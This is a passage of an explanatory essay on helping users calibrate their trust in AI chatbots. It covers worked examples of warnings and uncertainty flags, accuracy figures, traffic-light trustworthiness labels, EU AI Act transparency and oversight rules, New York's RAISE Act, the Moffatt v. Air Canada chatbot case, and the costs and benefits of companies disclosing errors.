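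| Assistant's accuracy | What the user does | Right among answers she follows | Right among answers she replaces | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Follows everything | 90 of 100 | none replaced | 90 |
| 90% | Ignores a random fifth | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| 90% | Ignores the ten flagged answers | 85 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 91 |
| 50% | Follows everything | 50 of 100 | none replaced | 50 |
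| 50% | Ignores a random fifth | 40 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 52 |

All the differences come from one calculation:

change in right answers = answers ignored × (user's accuracy on them − assistant's accuracy on them)

For the general warning, this gives a change of 20 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −6 right answers with the good assistant and 20 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +2 with the poor one. A general warning that people obey therefore does more harm as assistants improve. The flag gives 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +1, because the assistant is right on only half of the answers it flags.

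The example assumes that the user has a 60% chance of being right on every question, including those the assistant gets wrong. This is doubtful, since those questions are probably hard for her too. If she could answer only 30% of them, and did slightly better on the rest so that her average stayed at 60%, ignoring the flagged answers would leave her with 89.7 right answers, slightly fewer than if she had never seen a flag.

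It also assumes that she replaces doubtful answers with her own instead of looking them up. If she used a source that is right 95% of the time, she would get 91 right by checking a random fifth of the answers, and 94.5 by checking the ten flagged ones. The flag would therefore help her more and save her ten searches, so an easy way to check answers matters as much as the warning.

The example counts all mistakes equally. One wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than many wrong answers about films, so a warning that lowers the number of right answers can still be worthwhile if it prevents the worst errors. A company can also correct the errors itself. Fixing two of the assistant's ten would give the user 92 right answers with no effort on her part.

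### Doubt about an answer, and known weak spots

Developers are in the best position to flag doubtful answers because they can see a model's internal confidence, which an organisation that rents the model may not be able to see. Some methods need less access. Blanchard and colleagues point to one by Farquhar and colleagues that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. If five answers about whether a drug is safe reach three different conclusions, the answer should be flagged. The method multiplies the computing needed for each answer, and it misses errors that a model repeats every time.

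Flags may also drive away a company's customers, since people in the "I'm not sure, but..." experiment became less willing to use the system. A company could avoid this by flagging almost nothing. If it feared lawsuits more than losing customers, it could instead flag everything, which would catch every error but help nobody. A regulator could detect both tactics by asking for the error rates of flagged and unflagged answers, which are 50% and about 6% in the example above. If the two rates are close, the flag is useless, and if a company flags hardly anything, most of its errors will be among the unflagged answers.

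The organisation that offers a chatbot could describe the chatbot's known weak spots to users, since it sees its customers' questions and complaints. An airline, for instance, could find out that its chatbot often gets refund rules wrong. Such descriptions are among the few warnings that seem to have helped people catch errors. The main drawback is the testing, which the organisation has to repeat whenever the model changes, or people will check the wrong things.

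A company could easily write a dishonest list of its chatbot's weaknesses. It could admit that the chatbot writes poor limericks but leave out its mistakes about refund rules, or list so many weaknesses that readers treat the list as another general notice.

### Accuracy figures and feedback

With published accuracy figures for each kind of task, a user could see which part of the table applies to her. If a chatbot is right about drug interactions far more often than she is, she should use it to check them. Otherwise, she should ask someone else. She still couldn't tell from the figures which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

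An accuracy figure can also mislead users even when it is correct. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with help from a language model. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no more often than people using their usual sources. The gap was smaller for deciding what to do next, such as whether to see a doctor (56.3% for the models alone and less than 44.2% for people using them). A patient who was told that a model is "95% accurate" would therefore expect far too much from using it.

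Useful figures would therefore come from tests of people using the system. These cost more, because somebody has to recruit participants for each kind of task, and again for new versions. They also need an independent tester, because a developer that runs its own tests can pick easy questions, train the model on them or publish only the good results. Blanchard and colleagues describe Evolv, which marketed an AI security scanner as a weapons detector. By their account, the scanner failed to detect handguns, and the company removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. Evolv settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

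Prompt feedback on whether advice was right has stronger experimental support, since people adjusted their reliance on an AI when they learned the correct answers and hardly at all when they didn't. But giving this feedback requires knowing the correct answers. An airline knows whether it paid a refund that its chatbot promised, but the maker of a general chatbot rarely learns what happened to someone who took a painkiller on its advice. Finding out would mean keeping medical conversations and contacting users later.

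Companies could also influence trust a lot by choosing which outcomes to report. They could announce successes at once and failures months later. Contacting users only about mistakes is more honest but also distorts trust. In Guo and Yang's model, a person who hears about every failure and no successes keeps losing trust, however rare the failures are. Feedback on a random sample of answers would avoid both distortions.

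### Traffic lights for AI products

Labels could make some of this information easier to use. Several European countries already use the Nutri-Score, a coloured scale for the nutritional value of food. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a similar label on 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria. Their average age was about 35, 71 were men, and about half had a university degree.

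Participants looked at 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, each with an AI-generated picture and a made-up brand logo. Three quarters of the products had a label that looked like a horizontal traffic light, with the red, yellow or green circle filled in. Participants had read that the colour showed how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, which include safety, privacy and accountability. Half of the 16 products had an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through."

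People trusted products more, accepted them more readily and were more interested in using them as the label went from red to yellow to green. When they compared pairs of labels, they were also willing to pay more for the product with the better one. The slogans made no difference, with or without a label. The colours also didn't affect how people later rated the brands' logos, perhaps because they had seen each logo only once.

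Without a label, the fridges averaged 2.54 out of 5 for trust and the voice assistants 2.41, about the same as products with a yellow label. Pfeuffer's earlier study of data security and privacy labels found the same thing, but people in that study rated all the unlabelled products first, so they may have chosen middling ratings because they had nothing to compare the products with. In the 2026 experiment, unlabelled products appeared among labelled ones, which makes that explanation less likely.

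Pfeuffer regards the middling ratings as a bias and calls for compulsory labels, but a middling guess about an unknown product can be sensible. If a fifth of real products deserved green, a fifth red and the rest yellow, treating an unlabelled product as yellow would be right on average. The products in the experiment were invented, so they had no true level of trustworthiness to compare the ratings with.

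The experiment can't show that labels improve calibration, because Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random. She set no thresholds for them because, in her view, objective criteria don't exist yet. The results show that people understand a traffic light and respond to it, but they would have responded the same way if the green light was false. The participants had also just read an explanation of the label and passed an attention check, which shoppers would not do.

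The finding about unlabelled products is still a good argument against a voluntary scheme. A maker whose product would get a red label could leave it off, and shoppers might treat the product as if it had a yellow one. Shoppers could guess why the label was missing if they knew that labels were optional, but nothing in the experiment prompted participants to think about that. A compulsory scheme would prevent this, but somebody would have to set the criteria, test thousands of products and retest them after updates, and makers would have a financial reason to seek out the most lenient tester.

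The labels also had a stronger effect on people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, who trusted green products more and red products less than others did. The analysis was exploratory, and Pfeuffer warns that ratings near the bottom of the scale may have distorted it. If the pattern is real, labels would do the least for people who know the least about AI, even though they probably need them most.

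A single colour-coded label works better for a fridge than for a chatbot, because it doesn't show how reliable a chatbot is on a particular subject. Someone with high blood pressure, for example, might want to know whether a chatbot is reliable about drug interactions. A chatbot could be excellent on that subject but get a yellow label because of how it handles personal data, or be poor on it and still get a green one.

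### What the law requires in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the European Commission wants companies to interpret that exception narrowly. It probably covers ChatGPT's own website, but not a customer service chatbot called "Anna". Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

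This duty concerns what the source is, so a company can meet it without revealing how often the source is right. In the experiments on source labels, learning that a text came from an AI sometimes made people rate it a little lower, but it seldom helped them notice errors. The rule prevents people from being deceived into giving a machine the trust they would give a person, but it is unlikely to do much more.

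Another part of Article 50 may be more informative. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, such as health or politics, must label it unless a person has reviewed its substance or it was under editorial control. Correcting the spelling doesn't count as a review. If publishers label everything the rule requires and nothing more, the label will mean nobody knowledgeable has checked the text, which is a better reason for caution than AI authorship alone.

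The AI Act also deals with overreliance directly. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. Providers must enable the people who oversee such a system to understand its limits, override its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

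A company might try to meet the awareness requirement with only a notice or a training slide. Article 14 sets a stronger requirement for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however much they trust the system. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

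None of Article 14 applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2028. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), led to these dates. It also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because of the burden on small firms. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and the duty never covered the public. According to Pfeuffer, people often wrongly assume that AI in areas such as healthcare and recruitment already has safeguards.

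In the US, some states require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final text of New York's law, RAISE, on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's law. The reports will go to New York's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Each must include the date, a short plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

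These laws are aimed at severe dangers, such as a developer losing control of a model, so they would not normally cover a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen. In New York, members of the public can also report incidents, but IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that they can't sue under the Act. Neither the EU's transparency rules nor these reporting duties require a company to tell a user that an earlier answer was wrong.

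### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Users may still be able to recover their losses under ordinary law. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but the answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule.

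Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

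Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they would know which part to believe. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. A link to the correct rule would help a careful user, but it did not protect the company from liability.

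Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should have been 670.88 on his own figures for the two tickets, because he made two addition errors of ten dollars each.)

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court, and that Air Canada defended itself poorly, failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision doesn't mention any disclaimer beside the chat, so it leaves open whether one would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. An airline describing its own refund policy is also in a different position from a company whose general chatbot answers a question about medicine.

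Courts can be much less forgiving of professionals who rely on AI. Blanchard and colleagues describe how courts in several countries penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented. The lawyers had a duty to check the citations themselves, whereas Moffatt was entitled to assume that the airline had checked its information. One public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026.

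Regulators can also act against claims that raise trust without good reason. Blanchard and colleagues cite a $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. Stopping such claims may do more to calibrate trust than adding another disclaimer, because it removes a reason to trust the product too much. But liability could also push companies towards answers too vague to mislead or help anyone, such as a chatbot replying to every question about refunds with "please see our terms".

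### Does honesty about failures cost more than silence?

Companies have a defensible reason to say little about their failures, since seeing or reading about an error can put people off a useful system. In the example above, a user who gives up on the 90% assistant and answers everything alone gets 30 fewer answers right in every 100. If she gives it up because of a report of one rare error, the report does her more harm than good.

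The argument for candour is that people will find out anyway how reliable a system is, and will react worse if they weren't told. According to research Pfeuffer cites, misplaced distrust keeps people from adopting useful products, while misplaced trust leads to disappointment and less acceptance later. The betting game described earlier fits the finding about misplaced trust. People grew cautious after the AI made confident errors, but not when it generally showed lower confidence on its wrong answers.

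Much of the disagreement depends on how likely users are to discover a hidden fault. Suppose that announcing a fault would lose a company 5% of its users, and that being caught hiding it would lose 20%. Staying silent then loses fewer users on average if the chance of being caught is below one in four. Users soon notice many faults in code, so hiding those is pointless, but they may never notice bad advice about medicines. Companies therefore gain most from silence where users are least able to protect themselves, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory there.

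Requiring developers to disclose errors would also help companies that want to be honest. If one developer publishes a list of its errors and its competitors publish nothing, users may conclude that the honest one makes the most mistakes. They can compare products fairly only if every developer counts errors in the same way and reports them.

The two sides are also partly arguing about different kinds of candour. The evidence that errors drive people away comes mostly from experiments in which participants saw a system fail or read about a failure, without learning which of its future answers to doubt. A developer's announcement could be much more specific. It could state, for example, that the chatbot gave wrong advice in 40 of 20,000 conversations about painkillers and blood pressure tablets during one week in March, that the developer has since corrected the fault, and that it has contacted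 the 40 people. Anyone who asked about these medicines that week would then know whether they were affected. Everyone else would learn that the error rate in those conversations was 0.2%, which is a reason to keep using the chatbot for most things and to phone a pharmacist about these medicines.

Readers might not respond so reasonably. They might remember the 40 wrong answers and forget the 20,000 conversations, and nobody seems to have compared how users of a real product respond to such an announcement and to silence. Some loss of trust would also do users no harm. If an assistant is right only half the time, the user in the example does better without it, and a company that keeps her by staying quiet is protecting its sales at her expense.
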